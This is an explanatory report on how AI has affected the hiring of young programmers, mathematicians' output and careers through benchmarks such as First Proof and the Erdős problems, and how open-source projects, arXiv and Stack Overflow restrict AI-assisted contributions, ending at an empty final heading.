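Over-hiring during the pandemic is a good explanation for part of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, which leaves about 17 to explain. The boom may have mattered more for programmers, since their job postings more than doubled before collapsing. But a correction should end once employers have shed their excess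 staff, and by 2026 they had had more than three years to do so.

A US tax change also hurt software companies directly. Before 2022, a company could deduct programmers' salaries from its taxable income in the year it paid them. From 2022, it had to spread the deduction for software development over five years, or 15 for work done abroad. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on programmers used to owe no profit tax. Under the new rule, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed 21% of the remaining $900,000, or $189,000, despite having made no profit. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States.

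Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that their results hardly change when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations, so neither the tax change nor a technology slump explains the decline among, say, young accountants. But because this test excludes programmers, it can't rule out that either one reduced the hiring of young programmers. The tax change fits the occupation-specific shock that Crane and Soto found at least as well as ChatGPT does. It would also help to explain why postings recovered after mid-2025, but not why so much of the recovery went to senior staff.

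Offshoring is hard to rule out for the same reason. Jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do remotely, such as bank teller, have also lost young workers, so offshoring can't fully explain the decline across the economy. But programming is easy to send abroad, and US payroll records don't show whether a job moved to Poland or was replaced by AI. Remote work could also make beginners harder to train. Lambert and Schindler found in 2026 that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method with payroll data and found that the link remained.

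Finally, programmers may lose jobs because of spending on AI, even if AI doesn't do their work. A company that spends heavily on data centres or AI subscriptions has less left for salaries. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". This matters for forecasting because companies could hire again if they decide they have spent too much on AI, but would have little reason to rehire for work that an agent does well.

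### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

US employers cited AI as a reason for 121,401 job cuts announced from January to October 2026, about a fifth of the total. The figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work, and covers all occupations, not just programmers. Nobody checks whether AI took over the work or whether the cuts went ahead. No government agency counts job losses caused by AI.

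The monthly figures vary too much to measure what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May and 1,265 in October. In November the number rose to 20,992, more than 16 times October's figure, which brought the year's total to 142,393, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). A few large companies can change the total substantially. For instance, Procter & Gamble said in November that it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and few of those employees are likely to be programmers. Challenger stressed that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI, in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

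Firms have several reasons to attribute layoffs to AI when the cause is something else. Investors would rather hear that a firm has become more efficient than that sales are weak or that managers hired too many people in 2021. A company that sells AI can present its own layoffs as proof that the product works. A company may also cite AI when it cut jobs only to free up money for AI investment. But some employers probably avoid mentioning AI for fear of angering staff and customers, so the count of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high or too low.

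Layoff figures across all industries don't suggest a general wave of dismissals. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts through November, 41% fewer than a year earlier, but technology companies announced 178,450, up 16% (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The technology total includes salespeople, recruiters and all other staff at those companies, and it leaves out programmers who work elsewhere, such as at banks and hospitals.

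Even honest layoff announcements would miss most of what seems to be happening to beginners. If a bank used to hire 50 graduate programmers a year and now hires 30 without laying anyone off, the drop doesn't appear in Challenger's count of layoffs.

### Prospects for beginners and experienced programmers

It is well established that employers in the United States have hired fewer young programmers since 2022, and that the gap between young and experienced developers hasn't closed. AI is probably part of the reason. The pattern has persisted after interest rates fell and the tax rule changed, it is strongest where people use AI to take over tasks, and agents are best at small, well-specified coding jobs. But AI probably didn't cause most of the early decline. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the fall in exposed occupations becomes statistically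 significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably drove the earlier part. Nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much of the decline among programmers alone is due to AI.

Experienced programmers have not suffered a comparable loss of employment. Employment of older developers in ADP's sample has grown, and senior roles account for most of the recovery in postings. Some experienced programmers have lost jobs and taken a long time to find another, and a market at a third of its 2022 peak feels bad to people who remember that year. It is too early to be reassured, because the detailed payroll study ends in June 2026 and agents have kept improving since.

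If junior hiring recovered while agents kept improving, that would suggest that interest rates, taxes and over-hiring had mattered more than AI. If it recovered only at firms that make little use of agents, the case that AI had reduced it would be much stronger. For experienced programmers, the warning sign would be that employment fell among developers over 35 while colleagues of the same age kept their jobs, especially if firms were dismissing more of the developers. The most convincing evidence would come from a large employer that gave agents to randomly chosen teams and then published how many people each team hired over the next two years. Microsoft and other companies have already randomised access to coding tools to measure output, so they could do the same for hiring.

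## What AI has done to mathematicians' output and careers

Researchers can study AI's effect on programmers through trials and payroll records. In mathematics, the most careful tests measure what an AI system can prove without help, so they don't measure how much more a mathematician gets done by using one. Proving a clearly stated claim is only part of a mathematician's job, and somebody has to check the AI's proof.

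### The First Proof experiment

First Proof, the project whose funding Weinreich criticised, has run three rounds of ten problems each. In February, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented questions from the team's unpublished research, and the team kept the answers encrypted for a week while anyone could try them. OpenAI's model seemed to get five right and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. In the team's own tests, the best public models had solved only two. But nobody formally graded the answers, and the Harvard Mathematics Department notes that it could be hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided the models.

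The organisers therefore ran the second round themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*:

1. Mathematicians submitted problems from their research, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. They promised not to discuss the problems with any AI system that kept their data, and not to work for AI companies from March to September.
2. They tried each problem on several leading models for up to 30 minutes. Two problems dropped out because an answer followed quickly from published work. The models solved none of the ten that remained in the final set.
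3. The organisers ran four AI systems on machines they controlled. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.
4. Thirty experts graded the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

Four systems together produced passing answers to seven of the ten problems, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey for which nine of the authors had worked on one of the four. The best single system passed on six or seven, according to Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026). The systems did best on problems that resembled published results, although one solved a problem about random processes in a new way that impressed the referees.

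In the third round, in October, the organisers allowed longer proofs and introduced negative marks for wrong answers.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Expert referees | Expert referees, with negative marks |
| Best single system | 6 | 6 or 7 | 9 |
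| Solved by at least one system | 6 to 8 | 7 | 10 |

ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that calls several models and checks their work, got nine right in October. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven on its own. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other scores as four for MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege and none for Humanize. Siege left five problems blank, which was sensible because wrong answers, unlike blanks, could lose marks. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than Astra did alone, so adding software around a model doesn't always help.

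First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's $36. ProofCouncil got two more answers right, at an extra cost of about $926 each. Humanize, the only entry built on a model that anyone can download and run, cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every answer. Mathematicians who can't afford the leading companies' models are thus at a considerable disadvantage.

The rise from seven to nine is an imprecise measure of progress, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The organisers excluded problems that leading models could solve quickly, which made the second round harder than a typical week's work. But every problem had a fairly short proof that somebody had already found, whereas a mathematician working on an open problem doesn't know whether such a proof exists.

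Later results have made First Proof outdated as a guide to the limits of AI. Even before the October round, an unreleased OpenAI model had produced the 166-page Navier-Stokes paper, and the Riemann proof followed in November. On 2 December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) called the leading systems superhuman at solving open problems. First Proof is still a useful test of the AI that mathematicians can buy, though its referees found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten answers.

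### Success rates on Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed more than 1,000 problems, and AI companies have often announced solutions to them. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Later solutions were new, but the announcements seldom included the number of other problems the model had failed to solve.

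For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom chose in advance 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures still open in August 2026. Five models each had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The paper also describes an earlier test in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on every Erdős statement in a library of formalised problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives comparable figures for OpenAI's October release, which covered most areas of mathematics.

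| Test | Attempted | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent | 353 statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Bloom's list | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| Each of the four other models on Bloom's list | 68 | 0 | 0% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372, of which 63% in full | 9%, or 6% in full |

These rates aren't directly comparable. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and largely forgotten, while Bloom picked problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The Lean requirement also penalises a model that finds a correct argument but can't formalise it.

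By 29 October, 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is 25% of the list in under three months, and OpenAI's October release accounts for much of it. The figure includes every solved conjecture, no matter who solved it, how many attempts they made or whatever they spent, so it isn't a success rate.

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's October results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI attempted about 11 problems for every one on which it made progress, so if failures cost as much as successes, the total cost per result was about $1,100 to $11,000, still far less than a postdoc's annual salary.

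### How much mathematicians gain

None of these tests measured how much time AI saves a mathematician. Individual accounts suggest a substantial but limited gain. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reports being about 50% more productive, even though AI can do in minutes some tasks that used to take hours. Dynomight compares this to making planes ten times faster, which wouldn't make a trip from London to Rome ten times faster because travellers would still have to get to the airport and wait to board.

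Baker also uses AI for administration, teaching notes and summaries of recent research, so some of the benefit may be extra time for mathematics rather than faster proofs. But the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and mathematicians may misjudge their own speed too. A randomised trial like METR's would be a better test, but it would have to run for months, and its organisers, like METR, would have difficulty finding people willing to work without AI.

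Checking AI's answers can use up a lot of the time saved. In First Proof's second round, thirty referees met for two days and wrote at least two reports on each of 39 answers, none longer than 12 pages. If they worked full days and did nothing else, each answer took about a day and a half of expert time. In October, Astra wrote its answers for $3.60 each.

AI's style of writing makes proofs slower to check. The referees often found routine steps worked out in meticulous detail and little explanation of the hardest ones. Martin Hairer said in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) that it takes "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right". A Lean proof removes most of the checking, but a mathematician who wants to use the idea elsewhere still has to understand it.

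Counts of papers are a poor measure of what mathematicians have gained. In his August talk *The End of Mathematics*, Daniel Litt (2026) of the University of Toronto showed that the number of combinatorics papers posted each week to the preprint site arXiv had risen sharply, with smaller rises in other areas. He said it was unclear how many of the extra papers were interesting or correct, or whether anyone was reading them. Mathematicians were also asking and answering fewer questions on the website MathOverflow. That decline began before AI, partly because people had moved to other sites, but Litt thinks AI caused much of the drop since early 2025.

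Some of the extra output is also duplicated. Three groups produced very similar proofs of one conjecture in probability at almost the same time, and two of them disclosed that AI had found the result. Each group may have felt more productive, even though together they added only one theorem.

### Budget cuts and the job market

Michael Harris writes in Boston Review that 200 mathematics PhDs were "lost this year" in the United States. *Knowledge Collapse*, a summary of the essay, attributes the loss to cuts to graduate programmes. US universities usually award roughly 2,000 mathematics doctorates a year, so the loss is serious, but AI is an unlikely cause because US departments make most of their doctoral offers by April, and AI's first famous result of 2026 came in May.

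Public funding had already become less secure, for reasons unrelated to machines proving theorems. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of mathematical research, by more than half. The foundation awarded about 1,500 graduate fellowships that year, down from about 2,000. It also suspended grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, including one of Terence Tao's, until a court ordered it to restore them.

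The 2026–27 hiring season is the first in which US departments can react to the summer and autumn's results. They advertise mainly in autumn and make many of their offers in the new year, so any effect will be hard to see before spring. Even then, a fall in posts could be due to either AI or the federal budget. Comparing mathematics with a subject that depends on the same budget but has been less affected by AI, such as geology, could help separate the two. If mathematics departments cut posts much more than geology departments did, AI would be a more plausible explanation.

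Some established mathematicians have moved to AI companies. Cepelewicz mentions in *Mathematics may shift to more closely resemble the humanities because of AI* that Jacob Tsimerman joined OpenAI soon after winning his Fields Medal, and that Ronen Eldan left the Weizmann Institute for the same company. We can't tell from these two cases how many others have gone. When mathematicians leave, students lose a supervisor, and young mathematicians don't necessarily gain an opening, since someone on leave may keep the post.

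### Litt's worst case

Litt gave his August talk at a meeting of about 40 people at OpenAI's offices. The organisers asked participants to assume that AI would become reliably superhuman at mathematics, and asked Litt to describe a future everyone would like to avoid. He described one in which mathematical progress stalls even with such AI.

In the story, universities keep rewarding people for papers and solved conjectures. By 2027, the best way to advance a career is to treat AI as a "slot machine for conjectures", letting it choose problems, solve them and check the work. People can produce several short papers a day this way without learning anything. By 2028, computers can easily check most proofs, but mathematicians no longer follow the ideas in them. From 2029, models also develop theories and choose conjectures, and nobody has a good way to train the next generation. The Washington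 Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* describes how a university that pays mathematicians for papers then gets little that it couldn't buy from an AI company, and has little incentive to keep employing experts.

Litt says this is "not a prediction". He is optimistic by nature and expects mathematicians to adapt, though he thinks they urgently need to. He is optimistic even though he expects models to overcome their remaining weaknesses fairly soon. He has conceded a major bet about what AI could do in mathematics, according to Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*.

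He is hopeful mainly because he thinks a mathematician's job is to understand things. In an essay discussed by Scientific American, he imagined a library containing every possible proof. Mathematicians who found it could never prove anything new, but he thinks they would be thrilled and start reading at once. This is convincing about what mathematicians would want to do, but it doesn't explain who would pay them. Hampshire (2026) worries about this in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, and expects universities to keep a few senior people at most, leaving newcomers to do mathematics in the evenings.

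### How far teaching protects posts

Avigad gave the best reason to doubt that universities will stop employing mathematicians, which is that other departments need them to teach their students. There is also a precedent for universities focusing on teaching. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that medieval universities mainly taught, while nobles and royals supported many researchers.

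But the precedent also shows that universities can teach without paying for research. Suppose a department teaches 120 courses a year. If each professor teaches three and spends the rest of the time on research, the department needs 40 professors. If the university decides that research no longer justifies the lighter teaching load and asks each professor to teach six, the department needs only 20 for the same number of students, and those 20 have little time for research.

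Tenure would slow such a change, because universities can't easily dismiss permanent professors. They would more likely leave posts empty when professors retire, or fill them with lecturers hired only to teach. As with programmers, established mathematicians would mostly keep their jobs while young ones found fewer openings.

### Finding a problem for a student

A doctoral student needs a problem that is open, within reach, and likely to stay open until the student finishes. Supervisors used to worry mainly about the first two, because they often knew the few other people who might be working on the problem and could ask them to leave it alone for a while. Now they also have to worry that an AI company or an amateur will solve it first. Castelvecchi reports that Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve an Erdős problem in April.

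First Proof's problems were about the right size for a student's first result. In the second round, contributors said their proofs had taken from several days to four or five months. In June, AI systems still couldn't solve some of these problems. No system made substantial progress on one that had taken Larry Guth about two weeks as a postdoc, spending a third of his working time on it. But in October, each problem in the new set was solved by at least one of the five systems, though no system solved all ten.

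Bloom's list gives a rough estimate of the risk over a whole project. If a quarter of the remaining problems were solved every three months, a problem that a student expected to spend 18 months on would have an 18% chance (0.75⁶) of still being open at the end. That is probably too pessimistic for most theses, since Bloom chose prominent problems and many of the solutions came from a single release. Obscure problems attract less attention, but this offers limited protection, since OpenAI tried about 4,000 in its October project.

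Supervisors could test a problem on the best available model before assigning it, as First Proof's contributors did, using a service that doesn't keep the data. But a later model may solve a problem that the current one can't. Supervisors could also keep the problem secret. Several of Litt's colleagues already refuse to discuss unfinished work, but a student who can't talk about a problem loses much of the help a department exists to provide.

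It would be more useful for departments to promise in advance that they won't reject a thesis because of a company's announcement, provided the student has an independent proof or can explain and extend the published one. They could do this without OpenAI's consent. The student would still need a hiring committee elsewhere that took the same view.

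## Do entry rules protect quality or protect insiders?

Members of a profession are gatekeeping when they decide whose work, and what kind of work, gets in. A hiring committee does this when it marks down a thesis because AI solved the same problem, and so does a maintainer who closes a stranger's pull request unread. Gatekeepers usually say they are protecting standards, while critics suspect them of protecting themselves. Sociologists had theories about this long before anyone used AI to write code.

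### How occupations guard their work

In *Economy and Society* (1922), Max Weber described how people competing for the same jobs or customers pick a trait their rivals lack, such as a qualification or a birthplace, and use it to shut them out. Sociologists use the term occupational closure for insiders restricting entry to an occupation to keep its rewards. A medical licence protects patients from quacks, but it also limits the number of doctors, which keeps their pay up. In *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979), Frank Parkin distinguished exclusion, which a group aims at people with less power, from usurpation, in which a weaker group tries to win advantages from a stronger one. A maintainer who turns away beginners is excluding them, while mathematicians who demand concessions from OpenAI are attempting something closer to usurpation.

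Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) describes how professions compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to do a task and to decide what counts as doing it well. For example, psychiatrists took over much of the clergy's work on people's personal troubles by treating those troubles as illness. A profession that loses a task may still keep the right to supervise it. Avigad's advice that mathematicians should "own" AI is a bid for that kind of jurisdiction.

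Thomas Gieryn (1983) used the term boundary-work for the arguments scientists use to separate real science from everything else. One of his examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who praised science as more practical than religion, and then as less practical than engineering. The Association for Human Mathematics was doing boundary-work when it denied that OpenAI's October papers were scholarship. The denial could still be correct, even though it suited the association.

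### What each explanation predicts

Entry rules that protect quality are likely to change with reviewers' workload, apply equally to insiders and outsiders, and let in good work made with AI. Rules that protect insiders are likely to keep out good work as well as bad, and to affect newcomers most.

Strictness toward newcomers is weak evidence by itself that a rule protects insiders. Suppose 80% of regular contributors' patches are worth reading but only 20% of strangers' patches are. A maintainer who cares only about quality will still be harder on strangers. A better test is whether a stranger with a good patch has an easy way to get it read.

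### What the surveys of open-source rules found

Four surveys cover these rules, each with a different selection of projects. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. Eaton (2026), in *Source-available projects and their AI contribution policies*, looked at 112 projects. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied only projects with explicit AI rules. They found 37 by screening the 800 most popular repositories and another 30 by following links from those. The analyst firm RedMonk collected policies from both foundations and individual projects for *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, and kept adding to the list until at least June 2026.

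| Survey | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hora and Robbes | 1,000 popular projects | 118 had an AI policy: 92 allowed AI and 26 discouraged it |
| Eaton | 112 projects | 4 had an outright ban |
| Yang and colleagues | 67 projects with AI rules | 40 mainly set conditions on AI, 14 mainly prohibited it, 13 mainly relied on general quality rules |
| RedMonk | 86 organisations | 72 had a formal policy, and most of these allowed AI |

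Bans are rare. The four bans Eaton found make up 3.6% of the sample. In Hora and Robbes' sample, 2.6% of the projects have policies that discourage AI, 26 in all, and some of those stop short of a ban. The 21% in Yang and colleagues' sample is higher because they left out projects without rules, and they warn against treating it as an estimate for all open source. Some bans have also softened. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, was among Eaton's four. It later allowed some AI contributions, according to Vanek in *SQLite won't accept AI-written code, but QEMU just opened the door*. The SQLite database's developers refused AI-written code around the same time, but they have long written nearly all of its code themselves, so AI changed little for outsiders.

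Most projects' written rules therefore admit good AI work, and their stated reasons also fit the quality explanation. RedMonk rated how much each policy emphasised quality, copyright and ethics, and found that most put reviewers' workload and code quality ahead of legal worries. But the ratings are one analyst's reading, and people protecting their own position would be unlikely to say so in a policy. The pattern of bans is harder to fake than stated reasons. Bans began in low-level system software, where reviewers are scarcest, as the workload explanation predicts. They have since spread to desktop programs and games, partly for philosophical reasons, which fits that explanation less well.

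The timing also fits poorly with the workload explanation. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pull requests, found that 15 of the 19 projects with guidelines on coding agents had mentioned them before receiving their first AI-assisted pull request. Those maintainers can't all have been responding to large amounts of identified AI work in their own projects, though they may have been reacting to trouble elsewhere or to unlabelled AI-written patches.

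### Projects that closed a door

Daniel Stenberg runs curl, a tool for transferring data that a huge number of devices contain. The project used to pay people who found security holes, and AI made it easy to invent them. Stenberg estimates that about 20% of the security reports curl received in 2025 were AI-generated junk. Fewer than one in twenty reports that year described a real vulnerability, down from more than one in seven at one time. Security reports can't wait like ordinary bug reports, so volunteers had to drop other work to investigate false ones.

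Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026. This removed the reason to send invented reports, but it did not ban AI, and curl's rules on licensing and quality are the same "independent if AI is used or not". A few months earlier, its maintainers had merged about 50 fixes for faults that a researcher found with AI tools. Honest bug hunters lost their payments too, but curl does not seem to be a case of insiders keeping out good work.

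The drawing tool tldraw is a less clear case. In January 2026 its founder, Steve Ruiz, began automatically closing every pull request from outside the company, good or bad. The project's notice called this "a temporary policy until GitHub provides better tools for managing contributions". Ruiz admitted that he had caused part of the problem. He had used AI to expand hasty notes into official-looking descriptions of work to be done, and outsiders' coding agents had then done the work. The staff kept using AI. Ruiz reasoned that once code is easy to write, a team that can generate its own has little use for a stranger's code and instead needs good reports and discussion from outsiders.

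The Ghostty project, which develops a program for typing commands to a computer, requires outside contributors to disclose all AI use and understand all the code they submit. Its maintainers are exempt, on the grounds that they have already earned trust. The rule therefore fails the test of applying equally to everyone, but the exemption is still defensible if a good record predicts good patches, which it presumably does to some extent. However, reviewers found a fault even in Torvalds's AI-written patches for Linux, so it is safer to exempt trusted people from disclosure than from review.

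Other projects do restrict their insiders. LLVM's rule covers everyone, and NetBSD's governs committing code, which only its approved developers can do, so it restricts insiders most directly.

GitHub has made it easier to treat outsiders differently. In February 2026 it let projects turn off pull requests or limit them to approved collaborators, and in June it added a cap on how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites both changes. The cap suits a project that only wants to save reviewing time better, because a stranger can still submit a good patch but can't submit forty at once.

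Jazzband, which looked after 84 Python projects, shows what can happen when anyone can join and change the code. In 2026 it announced that it was shutting down, which did not benefit insiders. *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*, on codenote.pages.dev, links this and other cases to the flood of AI submissions.

### Papers on arXiv

Volunteer moderators at arXiv check that a paper belongs there but don't referee it. At the end of October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had accepted them. The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many little more than annotated lists of references that a language model could produce in minutes. Researchers could still post new results.

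A second change affects beginners more. Before January 2026, someone posting to arXiv for the first time could qualify with a university email address. Now they must also be an author of an earlier arXiv paper, or else get a personal endorsement from an established author in the field. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor for an endorsement, but an amateur like Liam Price, who solved an Erdős problem with ChatGPT, may not know anyone to ask.

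There is good evidence that AI has increased the number of papers. Kusumegi and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), estimated that researchers who adopted AI posted about a third more papers on arXiv than they would have otherwise. They inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts, which is error-prone. They also found that polished writing was no longer a good sign. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without traces of AI, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers.

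Editors have long used the quality of the writing to decide quickly which papers deserve a close look. If that no longer works, they will need another shortcut, because they don't have time to read every paper closely. The easiest one is the author's name and university, so an editor who cares only about a paper's quality can end up favouring insiders.

### When users stop visiting

Maintainers may also be less welcoming because they now get less in return. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this. ("Vibe coding" means describing what you want and letting AI write the program.) Maintainers benefit from the attention their software brings, because users read the documentation, report bugs, and sometimes pay for consulting or an extended version. An AI agent can install a package without its user ever learning the package's name.

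The model has two opposing effects. AI makes software cheaper to build, so more people start projects. It also diverts users from the maintainer, whose reward in the basic version depends only on users who come directly. If v is the share of use that goes through AI, then:

reward per user = (1 − v) × the old reward

The number of packages that developers choose to share falls by the same proportion. If 70% of use goes through AI, both drop to 30% of their old level. With the values Koren and colleagues prefer, AI reduces the cost of developing a package by only about 12%, far too little to make up for the drop. Their formulas imply that developers start 74% fewer projects and that users end up about 36% worse off, even though the AI is useful to them.

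For as many people to start projects as before, the reward per user could fall by at most 11%. Users who come through AI would have to bring in at least 84% as much as direct users, or maintainers would have to get 84% of their income from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers, much as Spotify pays musicians.

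Their main real-world example is Tailwind, a popular toolkit for styling websites. Its creator reported that revenue was down close to 80% and that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023, even though more people than ever were using the toolkit. Tailwind fits the model unusually well because it found customers through its documentation.

The dramatic result follows almost directly from the assumption that maintainers benefit only from direct users. But many maintainers are paid by companies that need the software, and others write it for their own use. Organisations contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' working time. The model also leaves out the help maintainers get from AI with their own chores. It is convincing for small projects that depend on attention, but much less so for Linux.

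The model suggests that maintainers may restrict entry because they gain less from tolerating weak contributions, a motive distinct from both protecting quality and closure in Weber's sense. A maintainer who once put up with clumsy patches because some contributors became customers or colleagues has less reason to do so now that those rewards have gone. The resulting restrictions can look like an attempt by insiders to protect the same rewards.

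### Judging the author instead of the code

Experiments can separate reviewers' opinions of the work from their opinions of the person who did it. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code, telling some that its author had used AI and others that the author hadn't. Those who believed AI had helped rated the author's competence 9% lower.

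*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that, on an 11-point scale, ratings of the programmer's competence fell from 6.80 to 6.18, while ratings of the code's quality did not fall significantly, going from 7.02 to 6.90.

Some of this penalty could be fair, because if AI wrote half of the code, the code is weaker evidence of its author's skill. But that doesn't explain why women lost 0.83 points for using AI and men only 0.41 when the code was the same, or why reviewers who used the company's AI tool imposed no penalty while those who had never adopted it took off 0.90 points. The result favours the insider explanation, since the people who marked AI users down were those whose standing still depended on working without it. The support is modest, because the engineers were rating a stranger, not deciding whether to accept a patch.

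The penalty may also be temporary. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, ran a similar test on 447 Microsoft engineers, nearly all of whom used AI to write code. Each reviewed four pieces of code, randomly labeled as written by a junior or a very senior engineer, with or without AI. The AI label had no detectable effect, and the study was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the earlier one. Some engineers may have missed the label, which was one sentence in the description of the code change.

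Reviewers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labeled as a junior engineer's. The differences were small, 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and the label didn't affect how many comments reviewers left or whether they would recommend hiring the author. In earlier data from Google, senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of meeting strong resistance in review. Butler and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a third of that gap could come from reviewers judging identical work more harshly when a junior engineer wrote it.

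Prejudice against AI may therefore fade as more reviewers use it, while prejudice against beginners remains. Hiding authors' names during review could reduce the prejudice against beginners, but projects are moving towards rules that depend on knowing who the author is.

### Stack Overflow and the trouble with detection

On 5 December 2022, the volunteer moderators of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT, which had been released less than a week earlier. The moderators said that ChatGPT's answers were wrong too often, looked convincing, and were arriving by the thousand. The ban was a quality rule, but it was also a direct response to the moderators' workload.

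Enforcing the ban was harder. Moderators judged whether an answer was AI-generated by its style, how fast the user posted, and sometimes the output of AI detectors. In late May 2023 the company that owns the site told them to stop removing answers and suspending people on these grounds. It said that the detectors had an alarming rate of false positives, and that the suspensions fell mostly on people who had posted little or nothing before. Moderators replied that they had never relied on detectors alone and that the company wouldn't show them its data. On 5 June many of them went on strike, leaving spam and bad answers to pile up. The strike ended in August with the ban still in place, after the two sides agreed on which kinds of evidence moderators could use.

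The company had its own reasons to be lenient toward AI, since it was preparing AI products and fewer people were visiting the site. But its complaint about detectors was sound. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 answers, a detector that catches 90% of AI answers and wrongly flags 5% of human ones will flag 90 AI answers and 45 human ones. A third of its accusations would be false, even though the detector sounds accurate.

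These errors also affect some groups more than others. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of a set of essays by foreign learners of English as AI-generated, but hardly any by American schoolchildren. Newcomers also have no earlier posts to point to when someone accuses them of using AI. A rule written to treat everyone alike can therefore be hardest on outsiders in practice.

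Asking contributors to disclose AI use also works poorly. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) scanned 5,682 repositories behind widely used software and found an explicit sign of AI in 5.3% of the changes made in July 2026, up from 0.5% the previous August. Developers in Sonar's survey had already put AI's share of their code at 42%. The figures cover different people and count different things, but a gap that wide suggests that most AI use goes undisclosed. Since maintainers can neither detect AI nor count on contributors to mention it, many have started vetting the contributors instead.

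### Trust lists and beginners

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, released a system called Vouch in February 2026. A project using Vouch keeps a list of people vouched for by someone it trusts, and can automatically close pull requests from anyone else. It can also list people it has denounced. Projects may share their lists, so a contributor trusted by one can be accepted by others.

Beginners can still contribute to Ghostty. Someone who isn't on the list writes a short message, without AI, about what they want to change and why, and a maintainer decides whether to let them try. This takes the newcomer ten minutes and the maintainer perhaps one, much less time than reviewing a bad patch. Ghostty gives a stranger with a good idea an easier way to contribute than tldraw did.

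Shared lists are riskier because one maintainer's unfair denunciation can follow someone to projects where nobody knows what happened. People who already have friends in open source will find it easier to get someone to vouch for them, and they probably aren't representative of capable programmers. A fraud can also behave well for a few weeks to get on the list.

It is unclear how many beginners such rules discourage. Yang and colleagues studied the content of projects' rules but did not measure their effects. Researchers could count the newcomers who got a first patch merged in the year before and the year after a project restricted entry, then compare the change with that in similar projects that stayed open. If the number of newcomers fell while the quality of merged code stayed the same, the rule would be keeping out good work.

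### What insiders stand to gain

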